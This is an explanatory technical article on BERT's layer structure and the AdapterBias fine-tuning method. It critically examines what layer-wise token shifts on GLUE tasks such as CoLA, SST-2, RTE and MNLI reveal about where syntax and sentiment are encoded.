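# What the shifts learned in BERT fine-tuning show about where syntax and sentiment are encoded

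## What are BERT's layers, and what does it mean for one to encode something?

BERT is a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2018. Its smaller version, BERT-base, passes a sentence through twelve layers, one after another, and each layer revises the numbers that stand for each word. Researchers have done much work on what each layer contributes. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of the model.

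Some later evidence is a by-product of work on fine-tuning with fewer trained parameters. In *AdapterBias*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted BERT to new tasks by adding a small learned shift to the numbers that represent each word at each layer. On a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, the average shift was largest at the ninth layer, and they speculated that this layer can extract syntax. Whether that follows depends on what a layer does and what it means for a layer to hold, or encode, information.

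### One sentence on its way through BERT-base

An example input to BERT is "The keys to the cabinet is missing", which is ungrammatical because the plural *keys* requires *are*. BERT first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), at the front and a separator token at the end. The seven words are common enough to be one token each, so the sentence becomes nine tokens.

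*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) starts each token as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two texts it belongs to, since some tasks involve a pair. Each layer then turns the nine vectors into nine new ones of the same length. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. Layer 1 is nearest the input and layer 12 is at the top.

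A layer works in two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. It has twelve parallel parts, or heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, each 64 numbers long. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / 8) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / 8)

where 8 is the square root of 64 and the sum runs over all tokens. The head's output for token i is the average of all the values v, weighted in this way. That is how the vector for *is* can take up information about *keys*, four tokens back. The feed-forward step then treats each token on its own. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result to 768 again.

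Neither step replaces the vector. BERT follows the design of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which the layer adds the output of each step to what went into it (a residual addition) and then applies layer normalisation (LN):

x′ = LN(x + attention output)

x″ = LN(x′ + feed-forward output)

Layer normalisation has the following formula, as *Enhanced Transformer Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives it:

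LN(x) = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The mean and variance are calculated over the 768 numbers in one token's vector, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned gain and offset. For example, a toy vector (1, 3, 5, 7) has mean 4 and variance 5, so before gain and offset it becomes roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The vector (10, 30, 50, 70) gives practically the same result, because this step removes a vector's overall size and keeps only the pattern of its numbers.

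After layer 12, a small classifier multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a matrix with one row per possible answer and converts the results into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. The classifier has no access to the other eight vectors, so information about *keys* and *is* can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the [CLS] position somewhere in the 12 layers.

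### Pre-training, fine-tuning and adapters

The weights in BERT's layers come from pre-training on unlabeled text. Devlin and colleagues trained the model on two tasks, using about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. For the first task, they picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the originals from context. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. For the second, they gave the model two passages and trained it to predict from the [CLS] vector whether the second actually followed the first. They caution that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

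To apply BERT to a task, researchers add a classifier and continue training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. In the original BERT paper, this took three passes over the data for each sentence-classification task. Full fine-tuning can change all 110 million weights of BERT-base. Its drawback is storage, since each task needs its own complete copy of the model.

Adapters avoid this. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small trainable modules into BERT and froze the original weights. On a standard set of language tasks, they came within 0.4% of the performance of full fine-tuning while adding weights equal to 3.6% of the model for each task. AdapterBias is also an adapter method, with a much simpler module. Adapters also make it easier to see where a task alters a model, because most or all of the changes from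 training are in the added modules, which one can inspect layer by layer.

### Four tasks

The standard set is *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which has nine English tasks. Four of its datasets matter for the layer question. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In RTE and MNLI, it judges whether one text follows from another. RTE has two labels, entailment and not entailment, while MNLI has three because it separates contradiction from cases where the first text doesn't settle whether the second is true. In the table below, the CoLA sentence is a real item and the other three are made up. The scores come from Devlin and colleagues and are for BERT-base after full fine-tuning.

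| Dataset | Example | Correct answer | Training examples | BERT-base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | "many evidence was provided." | unacceptable | 8,500 | 0.521 (Matthews correlation) |
| SST-2 | "A dull script and an even duller ending." | negative | 67,000 | 93.5% (accuracy) |
| RTE | "The museum reopened on Monday after two years of repairs." / "The museum had been closed." | entailment | 2,500 | 66.4% (accuracy) |
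| MNLI | "She took the early train to Leeds." / "She stayed at home all day." | contradiction | 393,000 | 84.6% (accuracy) |

The MNLI figure is for test items from the same genres as the training data; accuracy on other genres was 83.4%. The corpus, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), is large and deliberately varied, covering ten genres of written and spoken English.

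CoLA has a different score because its classes are unequal. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, and 70.5% of them are acceptable. A program that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time without any knowledge of grammar. The Matthews correlation corrects for this. If TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the program gets right, FP the number it wrongly accepts and FN the number it wrongly rejects, then

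MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, and a model accepts 65 of those and rejects 15 of the 30 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its Matthews correlation is 0.49. Five linguistics PhD students averaged 0.697 on a sample of 200 CoLA sentences.

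Fu and colleagues call CoLA a syntactic task, which is mostly fair, but Warstadt and colleagues also included errors of word form ("Maryann should leaving") and of meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). Part of a layer's importance for CoLA could therefore come from something other than syntax.

### Probes

Researchers usually test what a layer contains with a probe, a small classifier trained on the representations of a model whose weights stay fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. For example, to test whether layer 6 encodes the tense of a sentence's main verb, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences with known tense through BERT and saves one vector per sentence from that layer, such as the one at [CLS]. The researcher then trains the probe to predict tense from some of these vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for each of the twelve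 layers gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

The simplest probe is linear. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its prediction is

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the saved vector, W and b are the weights that the researcher fits, and g turns the result into a choice between labels.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov lists several: always guessing the most common label, probing a copy of the network with random weights, or giving the probe a task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. Probes of random networks do surprisingly well, so raw accuracy tends to overstate what a layer encodes. A probe's failure is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may miss a structure that a non-linear one recovers from the same vectors.

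### Readable, used, changed

When someone writes that layer L encodes property P, they may mean that P is readable at L, meaning a probe on that layer's representations predicts P clearly better than the baselines. They may mean that the model uses P at L, so removing or altering P in those representations changes the model's answer. Or, as with the AdapterBias result, the evidence may be that L is the layer that changes most during fine-tuning for a task about P.

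A probe can sometimes read a property from BERT's representations even though the model isn't using it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed this in BERT-base by erasing properties from the representations that feed its word predictions. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. Before erasure, a probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Erasing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could identify a word's broad part of speech (noun, verb and so on) 92% of the time, and erasing that cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.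 So although both properties were easy to read, the model was using only part of speech at that point.

A probe can also recover a property that is irrelevant to the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on MNLI pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. Probes still recovered tense from the sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were older and simpler than BERT, and much of the tense information came from their pre-trained word vectors. Without those vectors, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%. Since all of BERT's layers are pre-trained, we should expect it to inherit more information in this way.

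Information can also be easiest to read at one layer and most used at another. Residual addition allows this because what an early layer writes can stay in the vector even if later layers don't use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model fine-tuned to count objects. It had the same shape as BERT-base, with twelve layers, 768 numbers per vector and a [CLS] token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the [CLS] vector with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in the [CLS] vector from an image with a different count changed the model's answer only in the final layers. The vectors at the objects' own positions showed the reverse. In the middle layers, probes read the count from them poorly, but swapping them changed the answer. This was one model tested on artificial images, but a study of a large language model found a similar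 mismatch. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found that a conversation partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Changing it there moved a reading at the last layer by 1% of the full difference, while the same change at layer 36 moved it by 86%.

Rogers and colleagues report wide agreement that syntax is most readable in BERT's middle layers, while fine-tuning changes the final layers most. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the fine-tuning tasks were not all about syntax.

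All three could differ even within one model and one task. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT-base on CoLA and asks where it encodes subject-verb agreement, the rule broken in "The keys to the cabinet is missing".

| Invented measurement | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on agreement (guessing: 50%) | 55% | 95% | 80% |
| Share of answers that flip after erasing agreement | 0% | 1% | 40% |
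| Change from fine-tuning (largest = 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Layer 3 changed most because CoLA's short textbook examples differ from encyclopedia prose. Training shifted every token of every sentence in the same direction, so the shift can't be used to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. At layer 6, the verb's vector contains clear information about the error from pre-training, but no later layer uses it. Layer 9 separately computes whether *keys* and *is* agree in number and writes the result into the [CLS] vector, which the answer depends on. A researcher who only used a probe would name layer 6 as the place where BERT encodes agreement. One who only erased information would name layer 9, and one who only measured change would name layer 3.

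Training changes weights in whatever way reduces errors. A layer may change a lot because the relevant information is easy to access there, which makes it a natural place for a useful adjustment. In that case, the large change is a fair clue to where the information is. But a layer may also change a lot because it lacked the information and training had to supply it, or because it responds weakly and only a large change has any effect. It is therefore unclear how strongly a large change at a layer indicates that the property is readable there, or that the model uses it there.

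## How does AdapterBias shift each token at each layer?

AdapterBias freezes BERT's attention and feed-forward weights and gives each of the twelve layers a new shift vector v of 768 numbers and a small linear function that computes one number, the token weight α, for each token. The layer adds α times v to the token's representation. All tokens at a layer share the same v, so their shifts differ only in length and in sign, since α can be negative. Fu and colleagues chose this design so that the few trained parameters would act mostly on the words that matter more to the task.

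### Inside one layer

The shift enters during the feed-forward step. Let hᵢ be the 3,072 numbers into which that step expands token i's vector x′ᵢ. The frozen model compresses hᵢ as usual, and AdapterBias uses the same hᵢ to compute the token weight:

αᵢ = w · hᵢ + c

Here w is a list of 3,072 learned weights and c is one learned offset. A sentence of m tokens gets m token weights, and multiplying each of them by v gives a matrix B, the outer product of v and α:

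B = v ⊗ αᵀ = (α₁v  α₂v  …  αₘv)

B has 768 rows and one column per token. Column i is the shift for token i, so the layer's output for that token is

x″ᵢ = LN(x′ᵢ + feed-forward outputᵢ + αᵢv)

The main text of the AdapterBias paper describes v as a shift added to the output of each layer, which could mean after the second layer normalisation. Other parts of the paper support the position in the formula, before that normalisation. The caption of the architecture diagram places the module right after the second feed-forward matrix, and an appendix describes the shifted representation as the output of the second layer normalisation, so the shift must be added before it. *Exploring Efficient-tuning Methods in Self-supervised Speech Models* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also attaches the module to the second feed-forward matrix. The shift can come before or after the residual addition, since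 additions can be done in any order, but its position relative to layer normalisation changes the result, as a small example shows.

Our example is "He washed yourself", an ungrammatical sentence from the AdapterBias paper, without the special tokens. We use representations with 4 numbers instead of 768, and an h with 3 instead of 3,072. We assume training has produced w = (0.5, −1, 1), c = 0.1 and v = (1, 0, −1, 2). To isolate the effect of the shift, we also assume that all three tokens would otherwise enter layer normalisation as the earlier toy vector (1, 3, 5, 7), which becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) before gain and offset.

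| Token | h | α | Shift αv | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | (0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.2) | (−1.30, −0.46, 0.38, 1.39) |
| washed | (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) | −0.2 | (−0.2, 0, 0.2, −0.4) | (−1.41, −0.41, 0.59, 1.23) |
| yourself | (1.0, 0.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | (2, 0, −2, 4) | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) |

For *yourself*, α is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 2.0, so its vector becomes (3, 3, 3, 11) before normalisation. Layer normalisation then recentres and rescales the sum, so the final change, about (0.76, −0.13, −1.03, 0.39), is not a multiple of v. By contrast, *He* hardly changes and *washed* moves slightly the other way.

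### How training sets the token weights

The training labels apply to whole sentences, so nothing in the data marks which words should get large weights. Training adjusts w, c and v together to reduce the classifier's errors. Let gᵢ be the gradient for token i at the point where the shift enters, meaning the list of rates at which the error E would change if each number in the vector there grew slightly. Then

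∂E/∂αᵢ = v · gᵢ  and  ∂E/∂v = Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ

The first formula means that training increases a token's weight when moving that token along v would reduce the error. The second means that tokens with large weights have the most influence on v. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) derives the second formula for a single added vector with a fixed weight.

At layer 12, only the shift to [CLS] can affect the answer, because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. This makes gᵢ zero at that layer for every other token. Training sets the layer-12 function to give [CLS] a useful weight, and the other tokens get whatever weights that function produces for them. At lower layers, every token's shift can affect the answer by reaching [CLS] through attention.

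### What the 64,500 trained parameters are

AdapterBias also trains the gain and offset of the second layer normalisation in every layer. For BERT-base, the count is as follows.

| Part | Parameters per layer | In twelve layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function (w and c) | 3,073 | 36,876 | 57% |
| Shift vector v | 768 | 9,216 | 14% |
| Second layer normalisation (gain and offset) | 1,536 | 18,432 | 29% |
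| Total | 5,377 | 64,524 | 100% |

The total matches the 64.5K that Fu and colleagues report, which leaves out the task's classifier. The match also confirms that the linear function takes the 3,072-number vector as input, since using the 768-number representation would give a total of only 36,876.

So over a quarter of the trained parameters lie outside the shift, and training parameters of this kind without it can come within about two points of full fine-tuning on average. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, trained only the classifier and the second layer normalisation of each layer in BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. Their nine GLUE test scores average 79.2, compared with 80.9 for full fine-tuning. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters gave 75.7. The gap from full fine-tuning was wider on CoLA, at 54.2 against 59.0. Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022),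 in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained only the gains and offsets of layer normalisation in BERT-base. Across eight datasets, mostly outside GLUE, this averaged 74.3 against 76.3 for full fine-tuning, and on SST-2 it did slightly better, at 91.4% against 90.9%.

Token weights alone can miss places where a task changed BERT, because a layer can adapt through its gain and offset while its token weights stay small. The offset acts as a second shift, adding the same 768 numbers to every token after normalisation, and α does not reflect it.

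### How BitFit differs

Most of BERT's internal steps multiply a vector by a matrix and then add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias term. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only these bias terms and the classifier. BERT-base has 8,448 bias numbers per layer, including layer normalisation offsets, or about 101,000 across its twelve layers, which is 0.09% of the model. On GLUE validation data, BitFit averaged 82.4, full fine-tuning 82.3, and training only the classifier 62.1.

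Fu and colleagues present AdapterBias as an improvement on BitFit, which they describe as adding the same shift to every token. That is true of the bias at the end of the feed-forward step, which BERT adds directly to each token's vector, but other biases have effects that vary by token. For example, adding b to every query changes the attention score qᵢ · kⱼ to qᵢ · kⱼ + b · kⱼ. All tokens attend more to those whose keys line up with b, and what each of them picks up as a result depends on the sentence. (Adding b to every key has no effect, because it changes all of a token's scores by the same amount, which cancels when attention turns the scores into proportions. Consistent with this, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found zero change in the key biases.) The biases in the middle of the feed-forward step pass through a non-linear function, so their effect also differs between tokens.

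These indirect effects are a significant part of BitFit. In a model fine-tuned on RTE, the query biases and the middle feed-forward biases changed most, and training only those two kinds still gave BERT-base an average score of 81.1. According to *BEFT* (2025), it is still unclear how the choice of bias terms affects performance. The method in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) is a purer case of a uniform shift. It trains one vector per layer in larger language models and adds it to that layer's output for every token.

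Fu and colleagues also plotted how tokens from five SST-2 sentences moved in the model's last layer under BitFit and AdapterBias. With BitFit, all tokens moved in the same direction, while with AdapterBias, tokens from positive and negative sentences moved in different directions, which is consistent with α taking either sign. But the plots compare each token's vector before the feed-forward step with its vector after the second layer normalisation, so the movement includes the effect of the frozen feed-forward step as well as the shift.

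### Benchmark scores

For each task, Fu and colleagues trained AdapterBias with three random seeds, kept the run that did best on validation data and sent its predictions to the GLUE server for scoring. Training took 20 passes over the data for CoLA and RTE and 10 for SST-2 and MNLI, and the learning rate varied by task. The table gives the test scores for BERT-base, with the CoLA correlation multiplied by 100. The average covers eight tasks, with MNLI counted twice because it has two test sets.

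| Method | Trained parameters | CoLA | SST-2 | RTE | MNLI (same genres) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 110M | 52.1 | 93.5 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| BitFit | 0.10M | 47.2 | 92.4 | 65.5 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| AdapterBias | 64.5K | 51.6 | 93.1 | 66.1 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| AdapterBias without token weights | 27.6K | 45.6 | 91.5 | 65.6 | 77.9 | 75.7 |

AdapterBias comes within half a point of full fine-tuning on CoLA, SST-2 and RTE, but falls 3.7 points short on MNLI, which has far more training data. Its lead over BitFit is too small to mean much and comes mainly from CoLA, where it scores 4.4 points higher. BitFit is 3 points ahead on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, and has the better CoLA score in BERT-large, 62.0 against 60.0. Results also vary with the set-up. On BERT-large, BitFit averages 81.3 in its own paper but 80.1 in the runs for the AdapterBias paper, while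 AdapterBias averages 81.2. The AdapterBias scores are the best of three seeds, so they don't show how much the method varies from run to run.

Such a restricted change still works strikingly well. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take the success of BitFit as support for the view that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge the model gained in pre-training, and the same reasoning applies to AdapterBias. In speech recognition, by contrast, the frozen model lacks more of what the task needs. In 2023, Ng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adapter-tuning with Effective Token-dependent Representation Shift for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried AdapterBias on HuBERT, a speech model, with only a simple output layer on top. It got 26% of words wrong on clean recordings, compared with 6% for full fine-tuning. They suggest that turning sound into text takes a more complex, non-linear transformation than a shift can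 provide. When Chen and colleagues also trained a two-layer recurrent network on top of HuBERT, AdapterBias had an error rate of 5.5%, lower than the 6.4% for full fine-tuning. BERT's classifier on GLUE is simple, so the good scores there suggest that frozen BERT already computes most of what these tasks require, though they don't indicate at which layers.

### Removing the token weights

The last row of the table comes from an ablation in which Fu and colleagues removed the linear function and trained only v and the layer normalisations, so that every token at a layer received the same shift. The average score fell by 2.3 points, with drops of 6.0 on CoLA, 3.0 on MNLI, 1.6 on SST-2 and only 0.5 on RTE. They conclude that giving different tokens different shifts improves the method.

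The ablation also removed more than half of the trained parameters, but the smaller size is unlikely to have caused the drop. A version in which all twelve layers share one linear function has only 3,073 more parameters than the ablated model, for a total of 30.7K, and it recovered about three quarters of the loss, averaging 77.4 overall and scoring 50.4 on CoLA.

The stripped-down model is probably close to one that trains the layer normalisations alone, because a v that is the same for every token has almost the same effect as the layer normalisation offset, which can already add any fixed vector. If so, the token-dependent shift adds roughly 2 points on average and 6 on CoLA, and BERT can achieve the rest of its score by training its layer normalisations and classifier. This estimate is rough because the paper has no run with v removed as well, and when both parts train together, the shift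 may learn changes that layer normalisation could have made.

Some of the gain on CoLA may come from giving [CLS] a different weight from all other tokens, rather than from picking out words that matter for grammar. The ablation can't rule this out, because such a weighting is also token-dependent. The ablation gives no evidence about individual layers either, because it removed the token weights from all twelve at once.

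## Which layers shifted most for acceptability, entailment and sentiment?

When Fu and colleagues adapted BERT to CoLA, the average token weight was highest at the ninth layer. For RTE and MNLI, it was higher in the upper layers than in the lower ones. They don't say which layer shifted most for SST-2, so there is much less evidence on sentiment.

The average token weight at layer ℓ is

A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ |αᵢ(ℓ)|

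where αᵢ(ℓ) is token i's weight at that layer and N is the number of tokens. In the earlier toy example, the weights were 0.1, −0.2 and 2.0, so the average is 2.3 / 3, or about 0.77. Taking absolute values stops shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out.

### Acceptability and entailment

Fu and colleagues "speculate" that the ninth layer can extract syntactic information and that this leads AdapterBias to add its largest shift there. In support, they cite a probing study in which the ninth layer also stood out, on the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words were swapped. They don't test the explanation, for example by removing only the ninth layer's shift and measuring the change in the CoLA score. They also expected from the start that layers would differ, citing three earlier studies in which different layers of pre-trained models encoded different information.

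The claim about entailment is less specific, since it concerns the upper layers in general. Fu and colleagues take the similarity between RTE and MNLI as a sign that AdapterBias makes similar shifts for tasks with similar objectives. In support of this, MNLI has over 150 times as many training examples as RTE, so similar amounts of data can't explain the similarity.

But the two tasks have more in common than entailment. Both give the model a pair of texts, while CoLA and SST-2 use single sentences. Fu and colleagues also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0004 for both, compared with 0.001 for CoLA and SST-2. QQP, another GLUE task, would be a useful comparison because the model judges whether a pair of questions mean the same thing, and the learning rate was also 0.0004. If QQP's average token weights also rose towards the top layers, entailment would be a poor explanation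 for the pattern. The paper includes QQP scores but doesn't discuss how the weights vary across layers for that task.

### Gaps in the layer plot

Fu and colleagues show the averages only in a plot, with no table of values and no error bars. They state that the ninth layer is highest for CoLA but not by how much, so its lead over the eighth or tenth could be small. They also don't specify whether they plotted the best of the three seeds, one of the others or an average.

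The choice of run could matter, because training BERT on CoLA can be unstable. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, fine-tuned BERT-large on CoLA 20 times with identical settings. Five runs failed, with a Matthews correlation of 0. The other 15 averaged 0.582, with a standard deviation of 0.032. AdapterBias trains far fewer parameters and may be more stable, but without results from several seeds we can't tell whether the peak would stay at the ninth layer.

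It is also unclear which tokens went into the average. Fu and colleagues left out [CLS], the separator and padding (dummy tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length) when they analyzed individual words, but they don't say whether they did the same for the layer plot. Their length limit for CoLA was 128 tokens. If they padded every input to that limit and included the padding in the average, 119 padding tokens would make up 93% of the average for the nine-token example "The keys to the cabinet is missing". Those tokens don't affect BERT's answer, because its attention step ignores them.

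It is also uncertain which layer "ninth" refers to. According to the caption, the plot runs from earlier to later layers, with "the embedding layer" at the top. That normally means the input vectors that enter layer 1, but AdapterBias adds no shift there, and its parameter count fits exactly twelve modules. An appendix divides the layers into 0 to 6 and 7 to 12, which makes thirteen. If 0 stands for the input vectors, "ninth" probably means layer 9. If it means the ninth row from the top of the plot, it would be layer 8. The Hugging Face software used in the paper numbers BERT-base's layers from 0 to 11, so a row labeled 9 could also be layer 10. An error of one layer would hardly affect a claim about the upper half of BERT, but it would weaken the match with the probing study, which depends on the exact layer.

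The caption doesn't include the model's name either. It is probably BERT-base, since the word analysis used that model. The ninth layer would be well below the middle of BERT-large, which has 24 layers.

### Sentiment

The closest thing to a layer result for SST-2 is in an appendix, where Fu and colleagues say they chose the last layer to show the direction in which tokens move because "it has the most obvious shifts compared to the previous layers". They give no numbers, and "obvious" could refer to the average token weight or to how the plots looked. In the main text, they describe CoLA's peak at the ninth layer as "quite different from the others". If "the others" are other tasks, SST-2 presumably peaked at a different layer, but the phrase could also mean the other layers.

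In the plot described earlier, tokens from five SST-2 sentences moved in different directions under AdapterBias depending on whether the sentence was positive or negative. The plot reduces the 768 numbers per token to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each token appears twice, in a light colour before the shift and a dark one after, with red for positive sentences and blue for negative ones. Fu and colleagues conclude from the split in directions that AdapterBias can separate the sentences by label.

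If the token weights caused this split, their sign at layer 12 must depend on the whole sentence. Even a neutral word such as *the* would move in opposite directions in positive and negative reviews. This is plausible because attention has had many chances by then to spread the review's overall tone to every token. Sentiment would then be readable at layer 12 from the frozen feed-forward step's 3,072 numbers, which AdapterBias uses to compute α.

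That would be useful to know but hardly surprising, because the classifier can't answer without this information in the final [CLS] vector. The plot doesn't show whether sentiment was already readable at layer 5 or layer 10. Most of the movement it shows at the final layer also has no effect on the answer, because the classifier uses only [CLS] from that layer.

### A sparser model for CoLA

Another result that sets CoLA apart comes from an attempt to shrink AdapterBias. Fu and colleagues noticed that many weights in the linear functions ended up close to zero, so they trained a version that penalises non-zero weights. It minimises

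E + λ × (number of non-zero weights in the linear functions)

where E is the usual training error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A count changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so they used a smooth approximation.

| Task | Weights kept, BERT-base | Weights kept, BERT-large | Score change, BERT-base | Score change, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 26.2% | 83.2% | 51.6 → 53.7 | 60.0 → 58.0 |
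| SST-2 | 82.0% | 83.0% | 93.1 → 92.5 | 94.4 → 93.7 |
| RTE | 81.0% | 83.2% | 66.1 → 68.3 | 70.5 → 69.2 |
| MNLI (same genres) | 83.2% | 83.4% | 80.9 → 81.7 | 84.3 → 84.2 |

On BERT-base, the CoLA model kept only about 9,700 of its 36,876 linear-function parameters (26%) and still beat full fine-tuning, which scored 52.1. The models for the other GLUE tasks kept between 81% and 83.4%. But on BERT-large, the CoLA model kept as many weights as the others, and its score fell, so the BERT-base result doesn't establish that only a few of BERT's internal features are needed to pick out the words that matter for acceptability.

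The 26.2% may be a misprint. According to the paper's main text, the penalty saves about 17% of these parameters on average, but the average over all tasks and both models is 20%, or 17% without CoLA on BERT-base. Fu and colleagues may have averaged only the BERT-large figures, which also gives 17%, or the CoLA figure in the table may be wrong.

The paper gives the percentages for all twelve layers together, with no breakdown by layer. The case for the ninth layer's importance would be stronger if most of CoLA's surviving weights were there.

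### Which words got the largest weights?

Fu and colleagues also made word clouds from the CoLA and SST-2 validation sentences, sizing each word by the sum of its token weights over all twelve layers of BERT-base. Reflexive pronouns such as *yourself*, *himself* and *myself* stood out for CoLA, and adjectives such as *bad*, *awful* and *worst* for SST-2. These are sensible words to focus on, which supports the claim that AdapterBias gives larger shifts to words that matter for the task.

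The word clouds don't show where in BERT this happens because they add up each word's weights across layers. A word with a weight of 2 only at layer 2 has the same total as one with a weight of 2 only at layer 9. The appendix has separate clouds for the lower and upper halves of the model, but each combines at least six layers, and the paper doesn't discuss how they differ.

The word clouds may also leave out words with large shifts. The layer plot uses absolute values, but the description of the clouds mentions only a sum. If the sum keeps the signs, weights of 2 at one layer and −2 at another add up to zero, and a word cloud has no natural way to show a negative total. This might be why all three adjectives that Fu and colleagues name for SST-2 are unfavourable. Favourable ones such as *brilliant* could be missing from the cloud if they had large weights of the opposite sign.

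The explanation given for the CoLA result, that the dataset has many incorrect sentences with misused reflexive pronouns such as "He washed yourself," seems overstated. Warstadt and Bowman labelled the grammatical features of all 1,043 sentences in CoLA's validation set, and only 60 contain a reflexive pronoun. Some of those are correct, such as "Which pictures of himself does John like?" If about 30% of the set is unacceptable, as in CoLA overall, misused reflexives account for less than a fifth of the unacceptable sentences. A better explanation may be that when a reflexive appears, the sentence's acceptability often depends on whether the reflexive matches its subject. BERT seems good at checking this. In Warstadt and Bowman's tests, BERT-large's lead over an older recurrent network was especially wide on sentences with reflexives.

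A better test would compare the weight α of the last word in "He washed himself" and "He washed yourself". If α is equally large in both, the linear function may only be detecting reflexive pronouns as a type of word, which it could do without any syntax. If α is large only in the incorrect sentence, the token's representation must already reflect the mismatch with *he*, and the lowest layer where that difference appears would be evidence of where BERT has information about agreement. The word clouds can't be used to tell these cases apart because they combine all of a word's occurrences.

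### How syntactic is CoLA?

The speculation about the ninth layer also depends on CoLA being a test of syntax. Warstadt and colleagues tried to limit it to grammar in a broad sense. They removed sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour." They also removed examples that are unacceptable only under one particular reading, violations of schoolbook rules, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, and impossible made-up words. The remaining unacceptable sentences contain errors of word form, sentence structure or meaning.

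Warstadt and Bowman labeled three kinds of violation in the validation set, which gives a rough idea of the proportions. A sentence can have more than one kind.

| Violation | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or missing word | 65 | "He can will go" |
| Inflection or agreement | 62 | "Sally kissed himself" |
| Meaning | 31 | "many information was provided" |
| At least one of these | 145 | |

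The set has just over 300 unacceptable sentences. About a tenth have a violation of meaning and a fifth have one of inflection or agreement. Somewhat more than half have none of the three. Many of these, such as "What did you leave before they did?", presumably break rules of sentence structure, but the set has no separate label for purely syntactic violations.

The boundaries between these categories are debatable. "He washed yourself" would count as an agreement error, which a linguist could call morphological because changing the form of one word fixes it. But finding the error requires syntax, to identify the subject. The CoLA example in the first section, "many evidence was provided", has the same fault as the sentence in the table that Warstadt and Bowman class as a violation of meaning, though it looks like a simple grammatical mistake.

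CoLA also tests knowledge of individual verbs. About 14% of it comes from a single reference book on English verb classes. Warstadt and colleagues give an example: "The bubble popped" is acceptable but "The bubble blew" is not. The two sentences have the same structure, so a model can only tell them apart by knowing how each verb behaves. It is therefore reasonable to call most of CoLA a syntactic task, but the average token weight is calculated over all of its sentences, including those where the problem is a verb's meaning and those that are acceptable.

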